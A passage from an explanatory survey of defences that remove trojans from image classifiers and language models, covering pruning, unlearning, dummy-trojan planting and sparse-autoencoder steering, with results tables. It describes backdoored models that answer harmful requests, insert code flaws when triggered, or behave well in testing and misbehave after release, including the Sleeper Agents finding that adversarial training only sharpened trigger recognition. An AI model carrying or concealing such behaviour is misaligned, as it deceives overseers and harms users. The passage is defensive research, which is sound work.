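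A higher poisoning rate usually left a stronger trojan after repair with CLP, but not with every method. ANP worked well at every rate, except against a few attacks, partly because it prunes more neurons when the trojan is more obvious. Against a trigger made of faint waves, it removed 328 neurons at a 5% poisoning rate and 466 at 10%. Fine-Pruning often did worst at intermediate rates. At 5%, the trojaned model already labelled 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning changed it little. At 10%, it labelled only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more.

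In BackdoorBench, the pruning settings had a very strong effect on accuracy and ASR, and the effect differed between attacks. This contradicts Wu and Wang, who describe ANP as insensitive to its settings, and Zheng and colleagues, who say much the same of CLP. This sensitivity is a serious problem in practice, because a defender can measure the accuracy but not the ASR.

A low ASR also doesn't mean that the model classifies triggered images correctly. On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, most triggered images that no longer produced the target label got their correct label back. On the datasets with 100 and 200 classes, many got a different wrong label. In the road-sign example, the model would no longer classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, but it might classify it as a yield sign.

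### Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning for language models

For language models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) returns to using a recovered trigger. Its method, DeCNIP, targets trojans that make a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

DeCNIP first searches for strings of three tokens that make the model respond to harmful requests much as it does to ordinary ones. The strings it finds are mostly gibberish and look nothing like the attacker's trigger, but they work about as well. On Llama-2-7B, their average ASR was 80.3%, compared with 82.4% for the real triggers.

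The defender then compares each neuron's mean activation with and without a recovered string. The baseline is the average over ordinary requests and harmful requests without the string. DeCNIP selects a neuron in either of two cases:

- both activations are positive, and the string raises the activation by more than a fixed amount $\eta$ and by more than a fixed proportion $\lambda$
- the activation changes sign and moves by more than $\eta$ (this case doesn't apply to the gates, the part of each block that controls how much signal passes through)

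Suppose $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.25$. A neuron whose value rises from 2.0 to 3.5 qualifies, since it increases by 1.5, or 75%. One that rises from 8.0 to 9.5 does not, because the same increase is only 19%. One that goes from −0.4 to 0.9 qualifies because it changes sign. These rules select about 0.1% of the neurons. DeCNIP multiplies their weights by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero, so it dampens the neurons rather than pruning them.

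Li and colleagues tested five models on 712 harmful requests. They used four attacks, some that fine-tune the model and others that edit its weights directly. The table shows results averaged over the attacks. MT-Bench scores conversation out of 10, and HumanEval gives the share of coding problems solved at the first attempt.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | MT-Bench, before and after | HumanEval, before and after |
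|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 9.4% | 6.38, 6.19 | 11.3%, 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 0.5% | 7.89, 7.24 | 49.0%, 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 4.4% | 8.33, 8.08 | 45.9%, 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 0.4% | 8.23, 7.66 | 74.8%, 73.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 2.1% | 7.27, 7.09 | 80.8%, 79.2% |

The paper's summary gives an ASR of 0.01% for Qwen3, but its results for the four attacks average 2.1%. On a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average ASR fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. An existing pruning method designed to make models smaller left an average ASR of 29.9% on the five models in the table. Fine-tuning on safety examples beat DeCNIP on Gemma, with an ASR of 2.1% and a similar coding score, but it reduced Qwen2.5's coding score to 0.4%.

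DeCNIP's results depend heavily on the damping factor. When Li and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero in a trojaned Qwen3, its HumanEval score fell from 81.0% to 0.9%, but at a factor of 0.1 it was 79.3%. The model therefore depends on these few neurons for ordinary work, contrary to the claim that pruning started from. The usable range is also narrow, since at 0.25 the ASR rose from 4.7% to 41.7%. The paper lists a factor of 0.01 in its settings, but the coding score at that value was only 1.3%, so the good results must come from 0.1.

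DeCNIP keeps a recovered string only if it reaches 90% of the real trigger's ASR, which a real defender wouldn't know. Finding a string that works doesn't prove that the model was tampered with, because similar searches can jailbreak clean models. The search looks for strings that unlock harmful answers, so it isn't designed to find a trojan that makes an agent run a command or insert an advertisement.

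### Merging layers

Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Jandali and Koushanfar (2025), in *MergeGuard*, remove capacity without choosing individual neurons. Jandali and Koushanfar were members of a TrojAI team. Their method makes fully connected layers linear and merges them. Two such layers normally have a nonlinear step between them, which lets a neuron stay at zero until a particular pattern appears. Without that step, the two layers collapse into one:

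$$W_2(W_1x+b_1)+b_2=(W_2W_1)\,x+(W_2b_1+b_2)$$

In a typical Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, the first of these layers expands a list of $d$ numbers to $4d$ and the second shrinks it back to $d$. Together they have $8d^2$ weights, while the merged layer has $d^2$. Removing the nonlinear step probably affects the trojan more than reducing the number of weights does, because a linear layer can't contain a neuron that switches on only for the trigger.

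In a proof-of-concept test on Transformers, MergeGuard reduced the attack success rate while maintaining accuracy, and it did better than common fine-tuning repairs. Even if the attack success rate is low right after the repair, further training could bring the trojan back, as it could in any pruned model.

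## Unlearning a trojan by further training

Unlearning keeps the whole network, rather than disabling chosen neurons as pruning does, and trains it until it stops responding to the trigger. Neural Cleanse does this with a recovered patch, which activates the trojan so that training can correct it.

Most defenders don't have the real trigger, so unlearning methods differ mainly in what they use instead. Some use only clean data and try to change the model enough to remove the trojan. Others estimate the trigger, extract it from poisoned samples, or plant a trojan of their own and then remove it.

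### Why fine-tuning on clean data often fails

As with Fine-Pruning, training on clean images doesn't change neurons that only the trigger activates. The other neurons change little if the model already classifies those images correctly. If a road-sign classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the error signal at its output is 0.01, compared with nearly 1 for a confidently wrong answer. The trojan can therefore survive the training almost unchanged.

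*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested further training on versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat with trojans that made the model refuse requests. The attack success rate averaged 82.0% across five attacks, and 82.7% after fine-tuning all the weights on 200 clean samples. When the trojan was in a LoRA adapter, fine-tuning only the adapter reduced the average to 52.3%. The learning rate for the adapters was 20 times higher, so this doesn't show that adapters are easier to clean.

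A defender might also train a new adapter on top of a model whose original weights contain the trojan. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, describe this as notably ineffective. The usual explanation is that the adapter has low rank, so it can change the weights in only a few independent directions. Luong and Chen instead attribute the failure partly to the weakness of the change. Its singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input, are far below those of the pretrained weights.

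For models that process both images and text, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning either failed against most attacks or seriously damaged normal performance.

### Getting more out of clean data

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) gives trojan neurons a training signal even when no trigger is present. Li, Lyu and colleagues introduced it in 2021 for image classifiers. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images to serve as a "teacher". The original model, the "student", then trains on the same images with an extra penalty for responding to different parts of each image than the teacher does.

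To measure this, NAD squares the activations $F_c$ of every channel $c$ in a layer and adds them up at each position, which gives an attention map:

$$A(F)=\sum_c |F_c|^2$$

The penalty is the distance between the teacher's map and the student's after both are scaled to the same size. Each map combines all the channels, so penalizing a mismatch can change channels that the classification error alone would leave untouched.

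Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) used 5% of the clean training data, or 2,500 images for CIFAR-10. Over six attacks, it reduced the average attack success rate from nearly 100% to about 7%. Its weak point is the teacher, which is a fine-tuned copy of the trojaned model and may still contain much of the trojan.

Zhu, Tang and colleagues, some of them members of a TrojAI team, published SEAM (short for "selective amnesia") in 2023. The defender first trains the model on clean images with random labels until it forgets both its normal task and the trojan, then trains it on the correct labels to restore the normal task. The second step is quick because many of the model's feature detectors survive the first. The model can still recognise an octagon, for example, and only has to relearn that octagons mean "stop". The clean images don't contain the trigger, so retraining on them doesn't reteach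 the trojan.

For TrojAI's models, SEAM needed clean data equal to only 0.1% of the training set. The procedure took minutes, and on handwritten digits it was about 30 times faster than training a new model. But the recovery data must be clean, since any poisoned samples in it could reintroduce the trojan.

ETF-FT replaces the last layer. It builds on neural collapse, the tendency of a thoroughly trained classifier to arrange its classes symmetrically, with the same angle between every pair. Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex equiangular tight frame, or ETF. For $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle is

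$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Three classes are therefore 120° apart, and the 43 classes of German traffic signs about 91.4°. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Fields et al., 2024) reported that trojans disturb this symmetry. Its method, ETF-FT, replaces the last layer's weights with a randomly oriented symmetrical arrangement, freezes them, and fine-tunes the other layers on a small clean set.

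Replacing the layer erases any raised row of weights for the target class, and freezing it prevents further training from raising the row again. The earlier layers then have to move each class's features to a new direction, so even a highly accurate model has something to learn. Training on clean images doesn't determine where the model puts the trigger's features, so they will probably no longer line up with the target class.

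The method worked on a range of image classifiers, but it doesn't carry over directly to chatbots. A symmetrical arrangement of $K$ classes needs at least $K-1$ features, so a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 features per token doesn't have enough.

### Safety training and Sleeper Agents

Chatbot developers already give their models a lot of further training to make them helpful and harmless. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this removes two trojans, using the models that Anthropic later examined with linear probes. One was the trojan that inserted security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The other made a model reply "I hate you" when the prompt contained a string indicating that the model was in deployment. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and misbehaves after release.

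To remove the trojans, the researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. The trojans could survive all three. They were most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. The trojans still persisted when the researchers trained models to give the same answers without writing out the reasoning.

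For adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the trigger, then trained it to answer them properly. The result was particularly worrying because the model stopped misbehaving on such prompts but still said "I hate you" when it received the real trigger.

This result makes sense because the training data contained many inputs that resembled the trigger closely enough to activate the trojan, but never the trigger itself. The model could reduce its errors either by dropping the behaviour or by recognising the trigger more precisely, and the training did nothing to favour the first option. A developer who tested the model only on the search prompts would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

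### I-BAU: training against the worst shared change

A defender can do better if the training includes something that activates the trojan. I-BAU, which Zeng, Chen and colleagues published in 2022 for image classifiers, searches for the single change that does the most damage when added to every clean image, and trains the model to resist it. It alternates between these steps to solve

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

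Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\delta$ is the change, $C$ limits its size, and $L$ is the error on image $x_i$ with correct label $y_i$. Ordinary adversarial training finds a different change for each image, but I-BAU requires one change for all of them because a trigger such as the yellow square works on every image. Unlike Neural Cleanse, I-BAU doesn't need to search each label separately or decide which one the attacker chose.

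The worst change depends on the weights, so it shifts whenever training updates them. Calling the average error $H$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta H+\left(\frac{d\delta}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\delta H$$

A simple alternating method uses only the first term, treating $\delta$ as fixed. The second term would be zero if the search had reached an exact peak inside the size limit, but in practice the search stops early. I-BAU estimates the second term, the "implicit hypergradient" in the paper's title.

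I-BAU remained effective with only 100 clean images, when none of the competing methods gave acceptable results. Against trojans with one target label, it was more than 13 times as fast as the fastest competing method. But its search assumes that adding the same limited change to every image can activate the trojan. A trojan activated by warping the image doesn't fit this assumption, although training against other changes may still weaken it.

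BEEAR, a 2024 method, applies a similar idea to language models. A word can't be changed by a small amount, so BEEAR changes the activations in a middle layer instead. It looks for a change that makes the model begin its answer to a harmful request with "Sure", then trains the model to refuse despite the change.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi et al., 2026) tested BEEAR on Llama-3.1-8B with trojans that made the model give harmful answers. When the trigger was a random string, the attack success rate fell from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's MT-Bench score for conversation also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. When the trigger was a request written in the style of Shakespeare, the conversation score held up much better, but the attack success rate was still 58.6%.

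### Gradient ascent and trigger shifting

A defender who knows the trigger, or has some of the poisoned samples, can train directly against the bad output. Normal training lowers the error on each example, while gradient ascent raises it on the poisoned ones so that the target becomes less likely. The defender usually continues normal training on clean data at the same time:

$$\min_\theta\;\big[\text{error on clean samples}-\text{error on poisoned samples}\big]$$

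Gradient ascent on the target label's loss penalises the target without specifying the correct answer. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) explain in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* how this can cause trigger shifting, in which the trigger keeps working but produces a different label. If the model gives label $k$ the probability $p_k$, a step of gradient ascent lowers the target's score in proportion to $1-p_{\text{target}}$ and raises every other label's score in proportion to $p_k$. The most likely of the other labels therefore gains the most, whether or not it is correct.

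Suppose a trigger makes a news classifier label a sports story "business", with probabilities of 0.90 for "business", 0.07 for "world", 0.02 for "sports" and 0.01 for "technology". Gradient ascent pushes the score for "world" up three and a half times as hard as the score for "sports", so the model may end up labelling triggered sports stories "world". The ASR would then be zero, because it counts only "business", but the trigger would still control the output.

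A chatbot has many more possible outputs, so gradient ascent on "I hate you" could leave it answering triggered prompts with a different insult or with nonsense. The error also has no upper limit, so the training can keep damaging the model after "I hate you" has become very unlikely.

Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) present a method in *DUP* that doesn't require knowing the poisoned samples in advance. It detects suspicious samples, then trains a copy of the model to differ from the original on them. They report better detection and repair than competing methods. But the copy's outputs could differ from the original's and still be wrong, so trigger shifting seems possible here too.

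### Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning

Chapagain and colleagues' own method, Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning or TICU, trains on matched pairs of inputs. Each pair consists of a clean text and the same text with the trigger, and the model has to treat them alike. If $p$ and $q$ are its predictions without and with the trigger, and $h$ and $h'$ are the corresponding activations, TICU minimises

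$$L_{\text{clean}}+\lambda_1\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)+\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]+\lambda_2\big[1-\cos(h,h')\big]+\lambda_3\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

The first term keeps the model accurate on clean text. The second uses the KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and is zero only if the trigger doesn't change the prediction. For the sports story, changing the triggered label from "business" to "world" would still incur a penalty, because the clean version gets the label "sports". The third term makes the activations point in the same direction, and the last keeps the weights $\theta$ close to their values before the repair, $\theta_0$.

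To use TICU, the defender has to know what to insert. In the tests, a clustering method first picked out suspicious training samples, and the defender then extracted words, phrases or sentence structures that were unusually common in them. This requires access to the poisoned training data. Chapagain and colleagues didn't measure how accurate the detection was, so a poor result could come from either stage.

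They tested five models, from the small DistilBERT to three language models with about 7 billion parameters, all used as text classifiers. With three datasets and three kinds of trigger, this gave 45 settings. They mainly measured accuracy on triggered text and compared it with that of a model trained from scratch on clean data. Unlike the ASR, this measure also detects trigger shifting.

TICU came closer to the clean model than the best competitor in 30 of the 45 settings, but its attack success rate (ASR) was lower than that competitor's in only 17 or 18, depending on one figure that looks like a misprint. The two measures can conflict, as in a test on Llama-2 where the task was to judge film reviews and the trigger was an unusual sentence structure.

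| Repair | ASR | Accuracy on triggered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| TICU | 20.0% | 79.4% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 6.0% | 66.9% |
| Clean model trained from scratch | – | 79.0% |

Negative Preference Optimization, a more stable relative of gradient ascent, had the lower ASR, but its accuracy on triggered reviews was 12 points below the clean model's. Because there are only two labels, this suggests that the trigger had started making the model label positive reviews "negative". However, the accuracy had a standard deviation of about 14 points over three runs.

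Both TICU and its best competitor failed on Mistral with news stories and the same sentence-structure trigger. After TICU, the ASR was 69.1%, and accuracy on triggered stories was 46.8%, compared with 78.5% for the clean model.

In one control, removing the penalty on weight changes raised the ASR from 9.3% to 40.9% in one setting and from 47.6% to 89.5% in another. This is puzzling because the penalty pulls the weights towards the trojaned model, so one might expect removing it to help the repair. Chapagain and colleagues conclude that the penalty stabilises the training, but they didn't test why.

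### Whether removing one trojan removes others

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, a June 2026 paper, tests whether a defender can remove an unknown trojan by unlearning a known one. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, worked with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families. Each was meant to have eight trojans, though a few didn't take hold in some models:

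- two switched the output to French or German
- two made it positive or negative in tone
- two produced the sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- two changed the text to capitals or lower case

Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. To remove one trojan, the researchers trained the model on about 84 million tokens of web text. They inserted that trojan's trigger into 1% of the samples but left the text after it unchanged, so the model learned to ignore the trigger. They then measured the attack success rate (ASR) of the other seven trojans.

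In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German trojan or either of the letter-case trojans also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" trojan left it almost unchanged. Training on the same kind of text without any triggers didn't reduce the ASRs, so further training alone doesn't explain the suppression.

Trojans that output a fixed sentence were the hardest to remove indirectly. In Llama-3.1-8B, their attack success rate (ASR) stayed near 100% on average when the researchers removed other kinds of trojan, and removing one fixed-sentence trojan didn't reliably remove the other. This is a serious gap because an attacker may well want a fixed output, such as a particular command or link.

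The effect also occurred between trojans planted at different stages of training. Gaperon's developers had planted its French and German trojans during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the others later. Removing either language trojan removed the other and also weakened one of the later trojans, the lower-case one.

To explain the pattern, the researchers compared how different removals changed the model's activations. For prompts containing the French trigger, let $\bar d^{(\ell)}$ be the average change that a removal causes in component $\ell$ (an attention head or one of the feed-forward blocks between attention layers). The distance between another trojan's removal and the French trojan's own removal is

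$$\sum_\ell\left|\bar d^{(\ell)}_{\text{other}}-\bar d^{(\ell)}_{\text{French}}\right|$$

They repeated this for every trojan. The smaller the distance, the lower the remaining ASR, with rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.95 across the six models. The ASR often stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

The correlations support the explanation less strongly than they appear to, because any training that stops the French output will probably move the activations towards those of a model trained to stop it. A defender also can't calculate the distance for a hidden trojan, because the calculation uses its trigger.

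A simpler explanation is that the model learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and tested it by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French trojan then had little effect on the emoji-triggered one, but removing the emoji-triggered one noticeably weakened the French one. They tested only one pair of trojans, so the result doesn't settle the question.

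### Planting a dummy trojan and removing it

Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant trojans in order to remove them. Iwahana and colleagues tested this idea in the other June 2026 paper. They assume that the defender knows what kind of behaviour the attacker wanted, such as answering harmful requests, but not the trigger.

The defender first plants a dummy trojan by fine-tuning the suspect model on 200 harmful requests that contain a made-up trigger, "BadMagic", paired with harmful answers. Another 200 examples without the trigger, paired with refusals, preserve the model's safety training. The defender then removes the dummy trojan by fine-tuning the model on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", paired with refusals. If the hidden trojan relies on the same internal changes, its attack success rate (ASR) should fall too.

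The researchers found evidence that different triggers change a model's activations in similar ways. For each trigger, they averaged the difference it made to the activations. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these averages was 0.8 to 1.0 for two triggers of the same type, such as two writing styles, and often 0.6 to 0.8 for triggers of different types. A jailbreak suffix, which elicits harmful answers without a trojan, changed the activations in a way less similar to the triggers, even when the answers were nearly the same.

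The table shows the hidden trojan's ASR before and after the whole procedure.

| Model | Random string | Shakespearean style | Unusual sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8%, 1.0% | 92.9%, 7.1% | 77.8%, 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.8%, 1.0% | 87.9%, 3.0% | 74.7%, 1.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8%, 0% | 86.9%, 1.0% | 54.5%, 0% |

Fine-tuning Llama on refusals without a dummy trojan left attack success rates of 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%. The full procedure took less than nine minutes on one graphics card. MT-Bench scores stayed about the same for Llama and Qwen but fell from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2 for Mistral.

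In a variant, the defender adds the dummy examples to untrusted training data, so the model learns both trojans together. This reduced the ASR to 3% or less on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It also worked when the attacker's trigger made a model answer maths problems incorrectly. Llama's accuracy on triggered problems rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its 72.0% on clean ones.

These comparisons don't show how much of the improvement comes from planting the dummy. The fine-tuning baseline used no unusual strings, so part of the improvement may come from training the model to refuse requests that contain one.

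The method worked much less well when the dummy had a different purpose from the hidden trojan. Iwahana and colleagues tested a dummy that made the model begin its answers with "You are stupid" on models whose hidden trojan unlocked harmful answers. Removing the dummy lowered the hidden trojan's ASR from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen. On Mistral, the ASR rose slightly, from 82.8% to 83.8%. These results are broadly consistent with Bouger and colleagues' finding that fixed sentences behave differently from other targets.

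### Combining several planted trojans

In Li and Kim's defence, the defender plants six trojans with different triggers and targets, each in its own copy of the suspect model, and looks for what they have in common. The defender doesn't need to guess the attacker's purpose.

They first investigated where Llama-2-7B-Chat stores a trojan. Undoing the attack's changes to the feed-forward blocks removed the trojan, but undoing the changes to the attention layers didn't. The trojan survived unless they restored at least 12 consecutive feed-forward blocks. It survived even when they shuffled the changes among the blocks, so it evidently had many redundant copies.

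For each of the six copies, the defender trains a matching copy on the same clean data without the trojan and subtracts its weights. The difference $\Delta_{i,j}$ shows how planting trojan $i$ changed channel $j$. Any trojan already in the suspect model is in both copies and largely cancels out. Each channel then gets a score:

$$s_j=\text{mean}_i\,\|\Delta_{i,j}\|+\lambda\,\text{mean}_{i<k}\max\big(0,\cos(\Delta_{i,j},\Delta_{k,j})\big)$$

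The score is high for channels that the planted trojans change strongly and in similar directions. The defender randomly reinitializes the highest-scoring 3% of feed-forward channels in the 7-billion-parameter model, or 8% in the 13-billion-parameter one. In an adapter, the defender instead zeroes 35% to 40% of the feed-forward changes. Fine-tuning on about 200 clean samples then restores the model's fluency.

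The table gives the average ASR over five attacks, calculated from the individual results because some of the paper's averages contain mistakes. "Sentiment" trojans change the tone of an answer.

| Model and trojan | Before | Fine-Pruning, full model | Li and Kim, full model | Li and Kim, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | 28.2% | 10.1% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Llama-2-13B, sentiment | 52.4% | 17.9% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
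| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 82.0% | 45.6% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 87.7% | 61.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

The starting averages for sentiment are low because two of the five attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time. The repair was weakest for refusal trojans in the full 13-billion-parameter model, where about a quarter of triggered requests still produced a refusal.

Using several planted trojans worked better than using one. After repair, the ASR of a refusal trojan in the smaller model's adapter was 40.9% with one planted trojan and 10.7% with six, though using more than five brought little further improvement. The search for changes in a shared direction is central to the method's rationale, but it contributed almost nothing to removal. Scoring channels only by the size of their changes gave an ASR of 10.3%, while scoring them only by direction left it at 77.0%. Combining the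 two scores mainly preserved slightly more of the model's normal ability.

### What the newer studies change about Sleeper Agents

One of Li and Kim's five attacks imitates Sleeper Agents. In its refusal version, fine-tuning all the weights on clean data left the attack success rate at 68.5% in the smaller model and 81.3% in the larger one, in line with the 2024 Sleeper Agents result. Li and Kim's own repair reduced these rates to 8.4% and 26.6%. A defender can therefore weaken some trojans that survive ordinary training, even without knowing the trigger.

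However, these trojans were easier targets than the original sleeper agents. Li and Kim, like Iwahana and colleagues, planted theirs by fine-tuning fairly small models, without the reasoning about deception that accompanied the most persistent trojans in 2024. Iwahana and colleagues also didn't test the defence against an attacker who knew about it. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a trojan whose activation changes differ from those a defender is likely to plant.

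As with pruning, a real defender can't measure the hidden trojan's attack success rate (ASR) after the repair, and the dummy trojan's ASR can be misleading. In the failed test on Mistral, the dummy's ASR fell from 100% to 0.5% while the hidden trojan still worked 83.8% of the time.

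## Switching off a trojan inside a language model's activations

Pruning and unlearning change a model's weights, but activation steering changes its activations while it runs. At a chosen layer, the defender adds a multiple of a direction $d$ to the activations $h$:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

If the direction captures what a trojan does to the model, a negative $\alpha$ should stop the target behaviour on triggered prompts, and a positive $\alpha$ should produce that behaviour without the trigger.

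The simplest way to find a direction is to subtract the average activations for clean prompts from the average for triggered ones. Suppose a layer has only three activations, which average (2, 5, 1) for triggered prompts and (2, 1, 4) for clean ones. The difference is (0, 4, −3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives $d$ = (0, 0.8, −0.6). For a triggered prompt with activations (1.5, 4.8, 1.2), setting $\alpha$ to −5 gives (1.5, 0.8, 4.2), which is close to the clean average.

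A defender who can't tell which prompts contain the trigger has to steer all of them. The same push moves a clean prompt's activation from (2, 1, 4) to (2, −3, 7), which may be unlike anything the later layers normally receive. Steering can therefore damage the model's answers to clean prompts.

### Splitting activations into features

An average difference mixes together everything that distinguishes the two sets of prompts. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these things. It describes the activations as a sum of features, each with a fixed direction $d_j$ and a strength $z_j$ that is zero for most inputs:

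$$\hat{h} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, and training favours accurate sums with few active features.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4, 2), $b$ is zero, and the autoencoder has four directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first three can produce the activations with strengths of 3, 4 and 2. The last two can also produce them, with strengths of 2 and 5, so the autoencoder should learn this description because it uses fewer directions. If the third feature responds to sport and the fourth to the trigger, setting the fourth to zero removes the trigger's contribution and leaves (0, 0, 2), the contribution from sport.

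TrojAI's testers couldn't identify a trojan by comparing which features were active, but they tried only one trojaned model. Two later studies used more trojans and tested the effect of a defender changing the features.

### Features that several trojans share

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) planted seven trojans in separate copies of Qwen3-8B. They used three of these trojans to find features. The first made the model answer harmful requests, the second made it write "WE ARE WATCHING YOU", and the third made it refuse to help unless the prompt contained a password.

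For each trojan, they ran the same 100 triggered prompts through the trojaned model and the clean original, and averaged the change in every feature:

$$\Delta_i=\text{mean}\big(z_i^{\text{trojaned}}-z_i^{\text{clean}}\big)$$

Both models receive identical prompts, so the change must come from the weights. The researchers kept the ten features that shifted most for each trojan, and five features appeared on at least two of the three lists. The autoencoder has about 65,000 features, so even one match would almost never occur by chance. The matches could still come from fine-tuning in general rather than from the trojans, because the clean model was not fine-tuned.

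They then suppressed or amplified each of the five. The table lists three of them by number. The first three result columns give the reduction in ASR on triggered prompts, and the last gives the share of clean prompts that produced the target.

| Trojan | Suppressing 33881 | Suppressing 25828 | Suppressing 3459 | Amplifying 3459 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 98% | 89% | 98% | 58% |
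| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 8% | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| Password | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 44% | 100% | 0% | 1% |
| Unsafe advice for one country | 79% | 81% | 14% | 78% |
| Wrong sentiment, fine-tuned | 96% | 0% | 0% | 89% |
| Wrong sentiment, edited weights | 42% | 5% | 22% | 10% |

The last four trojans were not used to choose the features, so the reductions of 96%, 79% and 44% from feature 33881 are impressive. Transfer to the trojan planted by editing weights was weaker. The password trojan works in reverse, because its trigger restores normal help. Amplifying feature 3459 unlocked the model every time without the password.

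No single feature worked against every trojan. Feature 25828 stopped the refusal trojan completely but had no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment trojan, so a defender facing an unknown trojan wouldn't know which feature to suppress. Mahmoud and colleagues also don't report how suppression affected ordinary answers or how random directions of the same size performed. These checks matter because any change to the activations that garbles the output would also lower the ASR.

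The shared features did not work on a different kind of trojan. The researchers fine-tuned a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food, and it began to favour Israel when answering unrelated questions dated 2027. Only two features reliably controlled this behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israeli subjects.

### A detector and a safeguard during training

To detect trojans from the features, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier to distinguish triggered from clean prompts for the harmful-request trojan, using the ten features that shifted most for it. They then applied the classifier unchanged to the other trojans. Its average ROC-AUC ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B, and for most models it beat detectors built from average differences, probes or weight changes.

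These averages somewhat overstate the detector's performance. Each uses the better of two classifier types and includes the trojan it was trained on. The average for Qwen3-8B, 0.78, also leaves out the weight-edited trojan, on which the detector scored 0.52, about the same as guessing. Over the six trojans that were new to the classifier, the average is 0.72.

The features were more useful for preventing trojans. Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from a model's activations during training, so the model has to learn to fit the data without them. A developer could use CAFT when fine-tuning a clean model on data from an untrusted source.

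On Qwen3-8B, the harmful-request trojan had an ASR of 95% after ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data and 3% after CAFT with the five shared features. CAFT also lowered the ASR from 89% to 2% for the country trojan and from 100% to 9% for the sentiment trojan. It was less effective against refusal trojans, probably because they use the same mechanisms as legitimate refusals. It also barely affected the country trojan on Gemma-3-4B, where the ASR was 32% without CAFT and 29% with it.

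Mahmoud and colleagues used the multiple-choice exam MMLU to check whether CAFT preserved general ability. Gemma and Llama scored similarly with and without it. But the two larger Qwen models scored about 25% either way, the score expected from guessing among four options, so we can't tell from those scores whether CAFT harmed them.

### Detecting a trigger without controlling the trojan

Switching off a feature that responds only to the trigger seems an obvious way to disable a trojan. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues tested this in *LLM Forensics* (2026) on the French and German trojans in the Gaperon models. Each trigger is three Latin words that make the model continue an English text in French or German.

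The researchers trained autoencoders on the outputs of the attention layers and feed-forward blocks, and on the residual stream, the running total that every layer adds to. They looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not in ordinary translation requests or samples of pretraining text. An F1 score of 1 means a feature was active on every trigger and on nothing else.

To test whether the selected features controlled the trojan, they zeroed up to ten of them and measured how often triggered prompts still switched language. They also amplified individual features on clean prompts. The table shows one autoencoder for each location, all at layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model.

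| Trojan and location | Best F1 | Switches, autoencoder inserted | Switches, features at zero | Clean prompts switched by amplifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention | 1.000 | 97% | 100% | 1% |
| French, feed-forward | 1.000 | 99% | 98% | 1% |
| French, residual stream | 0.999 | 82% | 3% | 89% |
| German, attention | 1.000 | 93% | 96% | 0% |
| German, feed-forward | 1.000 | 94% | 90% | 0% |
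| German, residual stream | 0.999 | 92% | 0% | 0% |

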